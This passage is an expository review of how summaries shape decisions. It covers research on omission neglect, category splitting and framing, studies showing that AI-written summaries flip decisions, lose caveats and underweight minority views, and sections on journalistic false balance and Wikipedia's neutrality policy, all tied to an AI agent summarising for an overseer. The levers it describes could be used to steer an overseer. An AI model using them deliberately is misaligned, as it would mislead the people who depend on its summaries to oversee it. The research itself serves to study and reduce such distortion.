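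In two other versions, every hidden number was 70 for people who had guessed "above", so the correction was equally easy in both. The high numbers were all 130 in the simple version and 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150 in the complex one. People ignored the hidden numbers substantially more often in the complex version, even though they worked on it for longer. Dealing with the visible numbers seems to have left them less attention for the missing ones. A summary full of figures might have the same effect on an overseer, though Enke did not test summaries.

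According to the unravelling argument, if readers are sceptical of silence, a sender with an obvious motive has no reason to hide anything but the worst news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to the other. Senders revealed good news but withheld bad news, so the unravelling was incomplete. A likely reason is that many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

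People also neglect selection when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), participants played an investment game in which they could learn from how other people's investments had turned out. Others invest mainly in projects that look promising, so their results are better than those of a typical project. Participants didn't allow for this and became too optimistic. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because they were better at avoiding bad projects. An overseer is in a similar position when judging an agent's new proposals by how earlier approved ones turned out, especially if the agent is good at discarding bad ideas before it asks for approval.

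### Splitting one consideration into two

A summary can also shift a reader's judgement without leaving anything out. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people considered a branch of the fault tree more important when the tree showed it as two branches. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that the same thing happens when people rate how much the features of an option matter to them. A feature tends to get more total weight if the list divides it into several parts.

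Koehler, Brenner and Tversky explain in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that people generally consider an event more likely when its components are listed, and less likely when the components of the alternatives are listed. An overseer may therefore give a higher probability of failure if an agent asks how likely an update is to fail through a server fault, corrupted data or a mistake by staff than if it asks only how likely the update is to fail.

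The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people start by dividing probability evenly among the listed categories and then adjust too little. Suppose a reader who has no idea why a machine stopped sees four possible causes, one of which is human error. An even division gives human error 25 per cent. If the agent splits human error into "operator error" and "maintenance error", an even division among the five causes gives the two together 40 per cent.

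In the flood-defence example, the way the agent divided the considerations changed which ones its rule selected. These experiments suggest that the division would matter even if the overseer saw every consideration, because she would probably give "homes lost" more weight if it were split into "houses demolished" and "families rehoused". Both versions are accurate, and there is often no natural way to divide a subject. More detail can improve a reader's judgement by reminding her of real causes she would have forgotten, as the students forgot about the ignition when it wasn't on the tree. But she couldn't tell whether the longer list had corrected her estimate or inflated it unless she already knew the answer.

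### Deaths or survivors

An agent that has chosen its facts and categories still has to word them. If 90 of every 100 patients survive an operation, 10 die, so anyone who reads one figure can work out the other. In 1982 the American physician Barbara McNeil and her colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Both doctors and patients chose surgery more often when they read survival figures than when they read the matching mortality figures. Surgery carried a higher risk of death during treatment but better odds of long-term survival, so the mortality figures drew attention to its main drawback.

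Wording can also change what people believe the figures are. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which four groups answered differently worded questions about how deadly 13 conditions were. The researchers converted all the answers to deaths per 100,000 people with the condition. The table gives the averages for three of the groups.

| Condition | Asked for deaths per 100,000 cases | Asked for survivors per death | Told the number of deaths, asked for survivors | Actual rate |
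|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 13,011 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |
| Cancer | 10,889 | 160 | 21,749 | 37,500 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Influenza | 393 | 26 | 511 | 1 |

For heart attacks, the highest estimate is about 200 times the lowest. Both estimates come from questions about survivors, so thinking about survivors instead of deaths can't explain the difference. The numerical form seems to matter more. An estimate of 131 deaths per 100,000 means about 760 survivors for every death, and people may have written a large number without working out what it implied.

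None of these three questions was reliably the best, because the one that did worst on heart attacks came closest on influenza. Participants produced figures instead of reading them, so the experiment does not show how much an overseer would misread a correct death rate. But it does show that many people's sense of such quantities is too vague to keep the form of the agent's question from influencing their answers.

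### What helps readers, and how much

Paying for accuracy did not eliminate the neglect in Enke's experiment. Expertise helped more, but only partly. Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the fault-tree task with professional car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree, and sixteen saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The second group assigned 22 per cent to "all other problems", when the right figure was 44 per cent.

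The researchers concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to missing information as the students. But in their figures the mechanics did a little better than that, moving about 41 per cent of the missing share to the right place, while the students who saw the same tree moved 16 per cent. The groups were too small to measure the difference well. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* supports the difference, finding that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a short tree but still didn't correct fully.

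The simplest remedy was to ask people about the side they hadn't read. Brenner and colleagues gave 149 Stanford students one side of each of two court cases. Half of them first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. They learned nothing new about those arguments, but the gap between readers of the plaintiff's side and readers of the defendant's side fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average the students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, a sensible opinion that they hadn't used until they were asked for it.

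Enke got a similar result with an on-screen note that prompted participants to remember the numbers they couldn't see. The note reduced neglect by about half. The repeated feedback that helped receivers in Jin and colleagues' game is harder to provide at work, because an overseer may never learn what a summary left out.

Across the court-case experiments, the gap between the two one-sided groups ranged from 2.8 to 7.1 votes out of 20, or 14 to 36 per cent of the jury. The question reduced the largest gap to about 14 per cent. The students had nothing at stake in these cases. Someone responsible for the outcome might read more carefully, but might also be busier.

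The question and the reminder both helped readers who could work out roughly what was missing. Enke's participants knew that a hidden number was low, and the students could guess the defendant's case from the background. An overseer can remind herself that a list is incomplete, but she can't give wildlife the right weight if she doesn't know it is at stake.

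## How AI-written summaries change decisions

In the experiments on students and jurors, researchers chose what to leave out. Since 2021, researchers have been measuring how it affects readers' decisions when an AI system writes the summary and makes that choice.

### A summary made for one decision

In *Decision-Focused Summarization*, Hsu and Tan (2021) proposed that a summary should lead to the same decision as the full text. Most summarising software determined relevance from the text alone, so a summary of a patient's notes might mention a knee injury when the doctor wanted to know the risk of pancreatic cancer.

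Hsu and Tan tested the idea on Yelp, a website where customers review restaurants. They trained a model on thousands of restaurants to predict a restaurant's average rating after 50 reviews from the text of its first ten. They then had software pick sentences from the ten reviews so that the model's prediction from those sentences was close to its prediction from all ten, which they called *decision faithfulness*. The software also favoured sentences that covered the range of opinions and avoided repetition. The average squared difference between the two predictions was 0.0005 for this software, and 0.34 and 0.37 for two ordinary summarisers. The ordinary summarisers tended to pick positive sentences over negative ones.

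People gained much less from the summaries than the model did. Participants saw summaries of two restaurants whose first ten reviews gave the same average rating, and guessed which would be ahead by at least a star after 50 reviews. The model was right about 85.5 per cent of these pairs, whether it used the summaries or the full reviews. People reading the same summaries were right 54.7 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing. Readers of the other summaries did no better than guessing.

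The method works only if somebody knows which decision the reader will have to make and has past cases with known outcomes. The model also has to respond to the text as she would, and the gap between 85.5 and 54.7 per cent suggests that it may not. The flood-defence example has no later rating to train on, because the right plan depends on how much the overseer cares about wildlife. A model trained to choose between the plans would build in somebody's view of how much wildlife matters.

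### Decision flips in company reports

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on general-purpose language models. They used 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss the company's results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers talk to investors about those results. The documents came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, during the first three quarters of the 2025 financial year. The language model GPT-5.4 mini cut each document to 20 bullet points, 4 to 5 per cent of its original length.

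Two other language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, stood in for the investor. Each read a document or its summary and estimated the probability that the text pointed to a loss of more than 5 per cent on the shares in the next quarter ("bear"), a gain of more than 5 per cent ("bull") or something in between ("neutral"). The researchers averaged three readings of each text. They counted a decision flip when the most probable label for the summary differed from the one for the source.

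A language model may answer the same question differently the second time, so some decisions would change even without a summary. To measure how many, the researchers had the models reread the full source, which changed the decision for 7.0 per cent of filings and 5.7 per cent of calls. Reading the summary instead changed it for 31.5 per cent of filings and 24.9 per cent of calls. On average, a filing's summary moved about 15 percentage points of probability from one label to another, compared with 5 points when the models reread the filing.

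The result does not seem to depend on one summariser or one way of counting. Summaries from each of four models caused more than twice as many flips as rereading did. With five labels instead of three, plain summaries still flipped the decision on 36.0 per cent of filings. On a subset of the documents, summaries with 40 bullet points gave probabilities closer to those from the source than summaries with 20 did, but decisions still flipped much more often than on rereading.

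### Missing qualifications

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues used a language model to split each source into individual facts and sort them into three kinds. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in sales. Context facts change how someone should read a headline, such as the fact that the rise came from a single large order. The rest is boilerplate. Context made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but only 9 per cent of those in their summaries. The summaries of earnings calls lost less context because the calls are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullet points.

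The researchers then added the missing context facts to the summaries that had flipped a decision. Most decisions stayed flipped, but for filings the added context restored the original decision in 37 per cent of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16 to 19 per cent, so missing context seems to matter beyond the benefit of a longer text. For calls, the figures were 33 per cent and 19 to 27 per cent, a less convincing difference.

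When the researchers instead told the summariser to keep the comparisons and caveats that give each point its meaning, flips fell to 21.2 per cent for filings. For calls they fell only to 22.1 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. But in the same instruction, the researchers also told the summariser that its reader would choose between bear, neutral and bull, and asked it to preserve that judgement. Some of the improvement may therefore come from specifying the decision in advance, as Hsu and Tan's method does. An agent writing for an overseer with unfamiliar concerns would not have that information.

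Summaries of scientific research lose qualifications too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten language models. They looked for three ways of broadening a claim: dropping the quantity or group it applies to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people taking one of two weekly doses. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, a Meta model, omitted the doses, the period and the placebo comparison, and called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients.

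Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad claim of this kind. When the models were simply asked to summarize the abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's contained one. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they made such claims. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI-written summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI-written summaries.

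Most of these errors make claims broader. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3, so a doctor who relied on it every day might come to think that treatments work more widely than the trials had shown. But Peters and Chin-Yee did not measure anyone's decisions, and some of the changes they counted, such as a different tense, may be harmless. They tested the newer models in March 2025.

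News summaries have a related problem with *framing*, which guides how readers understand an event by emphasising some parts and omitting others. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, tested 27 language models and found framing more often in their summaries than in those people wrote. The rates were especially high for science and public health. Language models did most of the labelling, and the researchers checked it against 320 examples labelled by experts.

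### When two models disagree

In the study of company reports, summaries from any two of the four models led to different decisions on about one document in four. This is steering in the strict sense, because the models summarised the same source under the same limit. Some of this disagreement is chance, since the deciding models changed their decision about a tenth of the time when they reread a source. But some summarisers' errors also moved decisions towards bear and others' towards bull, so an investor who always used the same summariser would get the same tilt each time and have no other summary to compare it with.

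Lee and colleagues used this disagreement to check summaries. Two models, both told to keep context, each write a summary. An AI agent looks for points on which the summaries differ, searches the source for the relevant words and reads the passages around them. After at least four such checks, it rates each summary for exaggeration and coverage of the important material, and passes on the better one unchanged. In early trials the agent could also edit the summaries, but its edits tended to remove the context again.

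One case was an earnings call by Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. Its managers said they could not yet quantify the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system. They also warned that further problems were possible despite the losses already booked on older programmes. The first summary called Golden Dome one of the main new sources of growth and left out the warning. The second kept both qualifications, so the agent chose it. Gemini reached a neutral verdict from both the source and the second summary, but would have reached "bull" from the first.

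The table shows how often each method changed the decision.

| What the deciding model read | Filings flipped | Calls flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The full source again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| One plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A merger of two models' plain summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| One summary with instructions to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, after the check | 19.5% | 19.9% |

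Checking two summaries worked better than writing one plain summary, most clearly for filings. Its advantage over a single summary with context was too small to rule out chance. Picking one of the two summaries at random is a fairer comparison for the check itself. Compared with that, and with Gemini deciding, the check reduced the share of decisions that flipped from 22.3 to 20.3 per cent for filings and from 22.2 to 18.5 per cent for calls. Only the reduction for calls was statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from the instruction, and about one decision in five still flipped.

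A flip is a departure from the source, but the source may itself point to the wrong decision. The researchers also tried their method in a commercial product that forecasts share prices, and measured how well its forecasts matched the returns that followed. Forecasts from the checked summaries did 8.3 per cent better than those from the full documents, and 23.8 per cent better than those from plain summaries. The paper gives only these relative changes, so it is hard to tell how good the forecasts were. But the result fits the theory of inattentive readers, in which leaving something out can improve a decision.

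### What human readers do

The main limitation of this study is that language models made all the decisions and were instructed to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere. A human analyst might notice that a sales figure lacks a comparison and look one up, or might overlook a caveat that a model would have used. The 31.5 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often a summary would change a person's mind.

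Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that people were 32 per cent more likely to say they would buy a product after reading an AI-written summary of a review than after reading the review itself. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* gives the underlying figures: the 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases after reading summaries and 52 per cent after reading reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, so in relative terms readers of summaries were about 62 per cent more likely to say they would buy.

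The effect is large partly because the researchers chose examples in which the summary had changed the tone drastically, for instance from negative to positive. Across all the models they tested, which were small or old, about 26 per cent of summaries changed the tone at all. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, breaks down the changes for 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6 to 21 per cent of cases depending on the model. Only about 1 to 2 per cent went from negative to positive. The experiment shows how strongly people react to a drastic change, but the usual change in product reviews would probably make them slightly less keen to buy.

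Readers sometimes see both the summary and its source. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 278 Americans saw four Amazon products, each with an AI-written summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves. The researchers had edited some of the summaries so that praise became criticism. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after each step. The summary moved ratings about 0.9 points towards it when participants saw it first, and about 0.4 points when they had already read the reviews. When the reviews contradicted the summary, participants relied more on the reviews. They also ranked the reviews as more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

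This is fairly good news for an overseer who then reads the source. But four short reviews take a minute to read, and she usually asks for a summary because the source would take hours. If she doesn't read it, nothing would correct her first impression.

In a larger experiment, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 people saw imitation search pages on one of four disputed health topics. The pages had an AI summary about benefits, an AI summary about harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, the summaries about benefits made attitudes more favourable by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and those about harms made them less favourable by about the same amount, so the two groups differed by about half a standard deviation on average. The summaries had smaller effects on what people intended to do and which policies they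 supported, and only those about harms had a clear effect on these.

The researchers chose the slant in these last two experiments, so the results show how readers respond to a one-sided summary, not how often AI systems write one. Alessa and colleagues used changes that the models had made on their own, but only the extreme ones. A direct estimate of how AI-written summaries change human overseers' decisions would need ordinary summaries, a random sample of decisions, and a comparison group who read the full source.

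### Opinions that drop out

Sometimes the source is a collection of opinions, such as thousands of residents' replies about a town's plan. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten public questions, and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view and rated how well a summary represented it, among other qualities. The researchers used these ratings to train a small scoring model, which then graded the summaries of 18 language models. The summaries consistently represented minority opinions less well than majority ones.

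The grades only roughly predict how people would rate the summaries. The scoring model's correlation with human ratings was about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the grade of any single summary. General-purpose language models did much worse, with a correlation of about 0.20 at best, so a town would learn little by asking a second chatbot whether the first one's summary was fair to everyone.

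Other work suggests how minority opinions get lost. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yuanyuan Lei and others, which found that summaries of opinions can strengthen the majority's leaning and weaken the minority's. According to a 2026 paper by Favour Aghaebe and others, which they also cite, a model may settle a disagreement while writing about it. Readers can then misjudge the disagreement. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI summaries led people to see polarised social media discussions as balanced.

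Giving less room to a rare opinion can be reasonable if the overseer wants to know what most people think, but it is more dangerous if she wants to know what could go wrong. Suppose 299 residents like the look of a new flood wall and one points out that it would block the ambulance route. That objection may be the only reply that should change the plan.

Language models may be least likely to pass on what people know from personal experience. *DOCKET* (2026) compared people's comments to American government agencies about proposed rules with comments that language models wrote on the same rules. About 60 per cent of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16 per cent of the people's, and only 0.8 per cent of the models' claims drew on personal experience. This is indirect evidence about summaries, because the models were writing comments, not summarising them. But *DOCKET* argues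 that a summariser with the same tendencies would only give the agency a typical lawyer's view, which it already has.

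## Balance and false balance in journalism

Journalists have long followed the rule that a neutral summary gives both sides. An agent that followed the same rule would at least include the minority's view.

McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) explain in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* that balance and objectivity became standards as journalism became a profession distinct from the partisan press. In 1989 the media scholar Robert Entman described balance as giving "roughly equal attention" to legitimate spokespersons for the conflicting sides of any significant dispute. The rule stops a reporter from leaving out the side she dislikes, and it helps when she can't tell who is right. If two engineers disagree about whether a bridge is safe and she has an hour to write the story, she can't check their calculations, but she can quote both accurately.

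In Rawls's terms, the rule offers neutrality of procedure, and an editor can check whether it was followed by looking at how much room each side got. But a reporter can follow it without considering the evidence. *False balance* means giving two positions equal room when the evidence for them is very unequal.

### Global warming in the newspapers

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) measured false balance in news coverage of global warming. They found 3,543 news articles on the subject in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* between 1988 and 2002, and took a random sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether human activity was contributing to the warming. They judged this coverage against the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel had become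 increasingly confident that human activity was contributing.

Of the 340 articles, 53 per cent gave about equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of it. Another 35 per cent mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, the approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. About 6 per cent mostly cast doubt on a human contribution, and about 6 per cent presented only the view that humans were contributing.

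In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised the human contribution to global warming. Then the issue became more political, a small group of sceptics became prominent in the news, and from 1990 evenly balanced articles were common. Coverage moved towards an even split while scientists were becoming more certain.

People who want to delay a decision can exploit the rule of balance by supplying a second side. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan drafted by a group from American oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations, and leaked in 1998. The group proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. It planned to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

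Later counts found much less false balance. McAllister and colleagues sampled 17 newspapers in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from 2005 to 2019.

| What the article emphasised as the cause of warming | Four US papers, 1988–2002 (340 articles) | 17 papers in five countries, 2005–2019 (2,662 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Human activity | 41% | 90% |
| Both views about equally | 53% | 6% |
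| Doubt about a human contribution | 6% | 4% |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the later study covered different newspapers and included letters and editorials. But a study of the years in between also found that American coverage moved closer to the science in 2005 and 2006, so the improvement is probably real.

A newspaper can describe the science accurately in every article and still favour one side by what it chooses to cover. McAllister and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wetts, which found that three American newspapers gave press releases opposing action on climate change about twice as much coverage as those calling for it. False balance can also return when a new subject enters the news. According to *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, news coverage presented President Trump's September 2025 warnings to pregnant women about the painkiller and scientists' rebuttals as equally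 valid.

### How the BBC changed its rule

The BBC Trust, which then supervised the BBC, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to assess the broadcaster's science coverage. The resulting *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011) was mostly favourable, and researchers at Imperial College London found no significant factual errors in the programmes and articles they sampled. But Jones thought that BBC staff were sometimes "over-rigid" about impartiality and gave marginal opinions too much attention, as in coverage of the safety of the MMR vaccine, genetically modified crops and man-made climate change. Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC’s coverage* quotes his complaint that some reports suggested there were "two equally valid points of view" on whether the climate was changing.

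The BBC had already added "due weight" to its editorial guidelines in 2010. After the review it appointed a science editor and organised seminars with scientists, and nearly 200 senior staff attended workshops. According to the BBC Trust's *Trust Conclusions on the Executive Report on Science Impartiality Review Actions* (2014), the workshops taught that impartiality depends on how prominent each view is as well as on the range of views, and that editors should be guided by the scientific consensus, "if it can in fact be determined".

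BBC managers said it was hard to assess how the workshops had affected the output. But Jones told a debate in London in March 2014 that the BBC was still making the same mistakes, as Ponsford (2014) reports in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’ says prof*. Neither side offered a count of coverage before and after the change.

### Readers who know the count

Counting articles doesn't show what readers conclude from them. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) makes this objection to Boykoff and Boykoff's argument, citing surveys in which most Americans accepted the scientific consensus regardless of newspaper coverage.

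In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler, who had also worked on the court-case experiments, tested the effect on readers directly. The study used the answers of a panel of economists at leading American universities. Each of the 393 participants read one of four statements and how the panel had responded to it.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
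|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

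Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, each labeled as such. Although the exact figures were on the same screen, participants who read the comments perceived clearly less agreement among economists on the carbon tax and taxi fares, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the other two statements, where the economists were divided.

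Koehler also varied which comment came first. When asked whether there was enough agreement to guide policy, participants gave an average rating of 3.25 out of 5 if the agreeing economist came first and 2.87 if the other did. Of several measures, only this one varied with the order, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a writer who gives both sides equal space still steers readers by choosing which side to present first.

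In three further experiments, nearly 800 people estimated the overall scores of films from the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Some also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst. In all three experiments, the excerpts narrowed the gap between people's estimates for acclaimed films and mediocre ones. The effects were fairly small. In the experiment with the largest effect, the average estimate for acclaimed films was 84 out of 100 with the excerpts and 89 without.

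Koehler suggests several explanations. Readers may not account for how the comments were chosen, as many of Enke's participants did not account for hidden numbers, or they may see two camps and at first assume that opinion is evenly split. The effect may be stronger for news readers, because reporters rarely print an exact count beside the quotations, and the quotations are usually more vivid.

### Saying where the weight lies

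*Weight-of-evidence reporting* is the usual alternative to false balance. The American journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody proposed in 2005 that reporters should still describe opposing views, but also find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell readers. Reporters don't have to work out what is true themselves. Koehler's percentages were a precise version of such reporting, but the two comments still distorted people's impressions.

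Other tests have been more encouraging. Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian argument made participants think experts agreed less, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and even when the contrarian was not an expert. But participants who then read a statement about the weight of evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs and perceptions moved closer to the consensus.

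Broadcasters could instead show the weight of evidence by inviting more guests from the stronger side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested this in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, with 887 participants, nearly all of them students in Germany. Participants read about an invented disease and its recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion. In one version, three defenders of the vaccine faced three opponents, and in the other, five faced one. The discussion made participants less willing to have the vaccine, and the five-to-one version did not reliably reduce this effect, even when all the guests spoke. In the second and third experiments, at least 80 per cent of participants remembered how many defenders had taken part, so most had noticed the difference.

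A written warning worked better. In the two experiments that included it, students who first read an explanation of false balance lost less of their willingness to have the vaccine, although the benefit was small. The warning didn't tell them whether the discussion they were about to see was falsely balanced, so they had to judge that themselves. Someone who judged wrongly might use the same warning to dismiss a minority with good evidence.

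These results suggest that an agent that lists five points for one side and one for the other may not convey to its overseer how strong the evidence is. A sentence that directly states the weight of the evidence would probably convey this better, especially if it comes after the arguments. But none of the experiments tested summaries for a real decision, and in all of them the researchers already knew which side had the better evidence.

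### Who decides what counts as a side

Entman's definition requires "legitimate" spokespersons and a "significant" dispute, so a reporter has to decide who is legitimate and what is significant before she can give both sides equal room. Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, calls reporting that hides such choices "the view from nowhere", a phrase he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He thinks reporters who ask for trust by claiming to have no opinions are concealing the judgements behind their stories, and he would prefer that they tell readers their own perspective.

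Defenders of impartiality answer that it is a way of working, which reporters with opinions can still follow. The American journalists Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel argue in *The Elements of Journalism* that the method should be objective because the journalist can't be. The BBC Trust wanted critics of mainstream science to stay on air because experts are sometimes wrong and sound research will survive scrutiny. A reporter who has to telephone the other side may also discover that her story is wrong, which she might not do if she only had to declare her opinion.

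Both arguments seem right, since the routine limits a reporter's choices without removing them. Rosen's remedy helps less when an agent has no preferred plan to declare, as in the flood-defence example.

Weight-of-evidence reporting still requires judgement, because the reporter has to decide whose opinion counts as expert and which question to ask. Boykoff and Boykoff relied on the climate panel, while Koehler relied on economists from elite universities, whose answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. One economist disagreed that higher taxi fares at busy times raise consumer welfare, objecting that welfare is not the same as efficiency, and added, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." The count includes this economist in the 4 per cent who disagreed, although the objection was mainly to the word "welfare". An overseer who cares about the people who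 would lose could learn more from that comment than from the fact that 86 per cent agreed.

The choice of question can also make a dispute about values look like a question of fact. In a second count, Boykoff and Boykoff examined 367 articles on how to respond to global warming. In 78 per cent of them, cautious or voluntary measures got about as much attention as urgent or mandatory ones. They considered this biased too, because scientists had generally agreed that immediate and mandatory action was necessary. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that there was false balance about the science, but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff confuse what the science shows with what ought to be done. The objection is strong, because climate scientists can estimate how far the sea will rise but have no special authority on how much people should pay to prevent it. Whether those articles were biased therefore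 depends on where one draws the line between the scientific question and the question of what to do.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* called Boykoff and Boykoff's argument a case for censorship. The institute had an interest, since the Boykoffs' paper names it among the industry lobby groups that influenced American policy. The charge is also too strong, because the articles the Boykoffs judged closest to the science mentioned both views. But weight-of-evidence reporting gives a weak position less prominence, so the people who hold it have reason to ask who judged it weak.

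A reporter covering climate change can at least cite an international panel. An agent comparing two flood-defence plans for one town will rarely find that experts have taken a collective position on them, so it would have to estimate the weight of the evidence itself.

### When to give both sides

Balance works best in a dispute about values between known parties. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its main street to cars, and residents want quiet while shopkeepers want passing trade. No expert can establish whose interests matter more. Both groups can state their own case and complain if a reporter gets it wrong. If the report gives them equal space, readers can decide for themselves how much weight to give each side's interests.

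Giving each side equal space can still favour one of them. Boykoff and Boykoff note that an unfamiliar idea takes longer to explain than a familiar one, so equal time helps whoever defends the status quo. Showing the same number of points for each side may also hide a difference in the full list, as it did when the rule was to show the two strongest points for each flood-defence plan.

The rule fails on settled questions of fact, such as whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. It also fails when one side is much larger than the other, as with the carbon tax, where quoting one comment from each side gave half the space to 2 per cent of the economists. Most practical decisions combine facts and values. Whether closing the street would reduce the shops' takings is a factual question. If nearly all the evidence from similar towns points one way, a reporter should say so, while still giving residents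 and shopkeepers equal space to say what they want.

Disputes with more than two positions are harder to balance, because the reporter has to choose which two to present as "both sides". On automation and wages, 35 per cent of the economists were uncertain, more than the 24 per cent who disagreed. Koehler's participants read comments from an economist who agreed and one who disagreed, but none from one who was uncertain. In the town, a story about residents against shopkeepers could leave out people who want to close the street only at weekends, even though their plan might be the only one both groups would accept.

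## Neutrality rules at Wikipedia and in AI assistants

An agent with no expert panel to cite could still follow a general rule for estimating where the weight of evidence lies. The best-known rule of this kind is Wikipedia's Neutral Point of View policy. Editors wrote it in February 2001 as the English edition's first policy, according to *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026).

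### Room in proportion to the sources

Under the policy, an article should cover every significant view that reliable sources have published and give each one space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Editors call this *due weight*. The number of editors or members of the public who hold a view does not matter. If reliable sources split evenly, the article describes both sides. If nearly all of them agree, the other side gets a brief mention or none, which avoids false balance. The article on the Earth, for example, does not discuss the modern belief that the Earth is flat.

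A Wikipedia article can give a view too much weight by devoting too many words to it, putting it near the top, describing it in more detail or illustrating it with a picture. Editors also have to state undisputed facts as facts and attribute opinions to the people who hold them.

In 2003 Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's two founders, offered a rough test for deciding which views to include. A majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent supporters whom an editor can name. A view held by only a tiny minority does not belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in a side article, even if it is true and provable. This rule suits an encyclopaedia, because volunteers are in no position to check proofs, but it would be dangerous in a summary for an overseer. For example, a summary of 300 residents' replies would leave out the one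 person who noticed that the new flood wall blocked the ambulance route.

Wikipedia's due-weight rule is neutral in procedure, since editors apply it in the same way whichever view it favours. Editors weigh views by their support in published sources, but they also decide which sources to trust. They keep a list of often-discussed websites and class them as generally reliable, generally unreliable or worse. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, counted 880 websites on the list. The rule also needs plenty of published sources, which an agent comparing flood-defence plans for one town won't have.

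*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) describes how Wikipedia volunteers have written separate policies for more than two hundred language editions. Many small editions have no neutrality policy of their own. In June 2026 a working group proposed a short standard for all editions. Under this standard, articles summarize the information and points of view in reliable sources and should reflect the range of knowledge in those sources. The standard does not mention proportion, so an edition that adopted only this text would have no rule about how much space to give each view.

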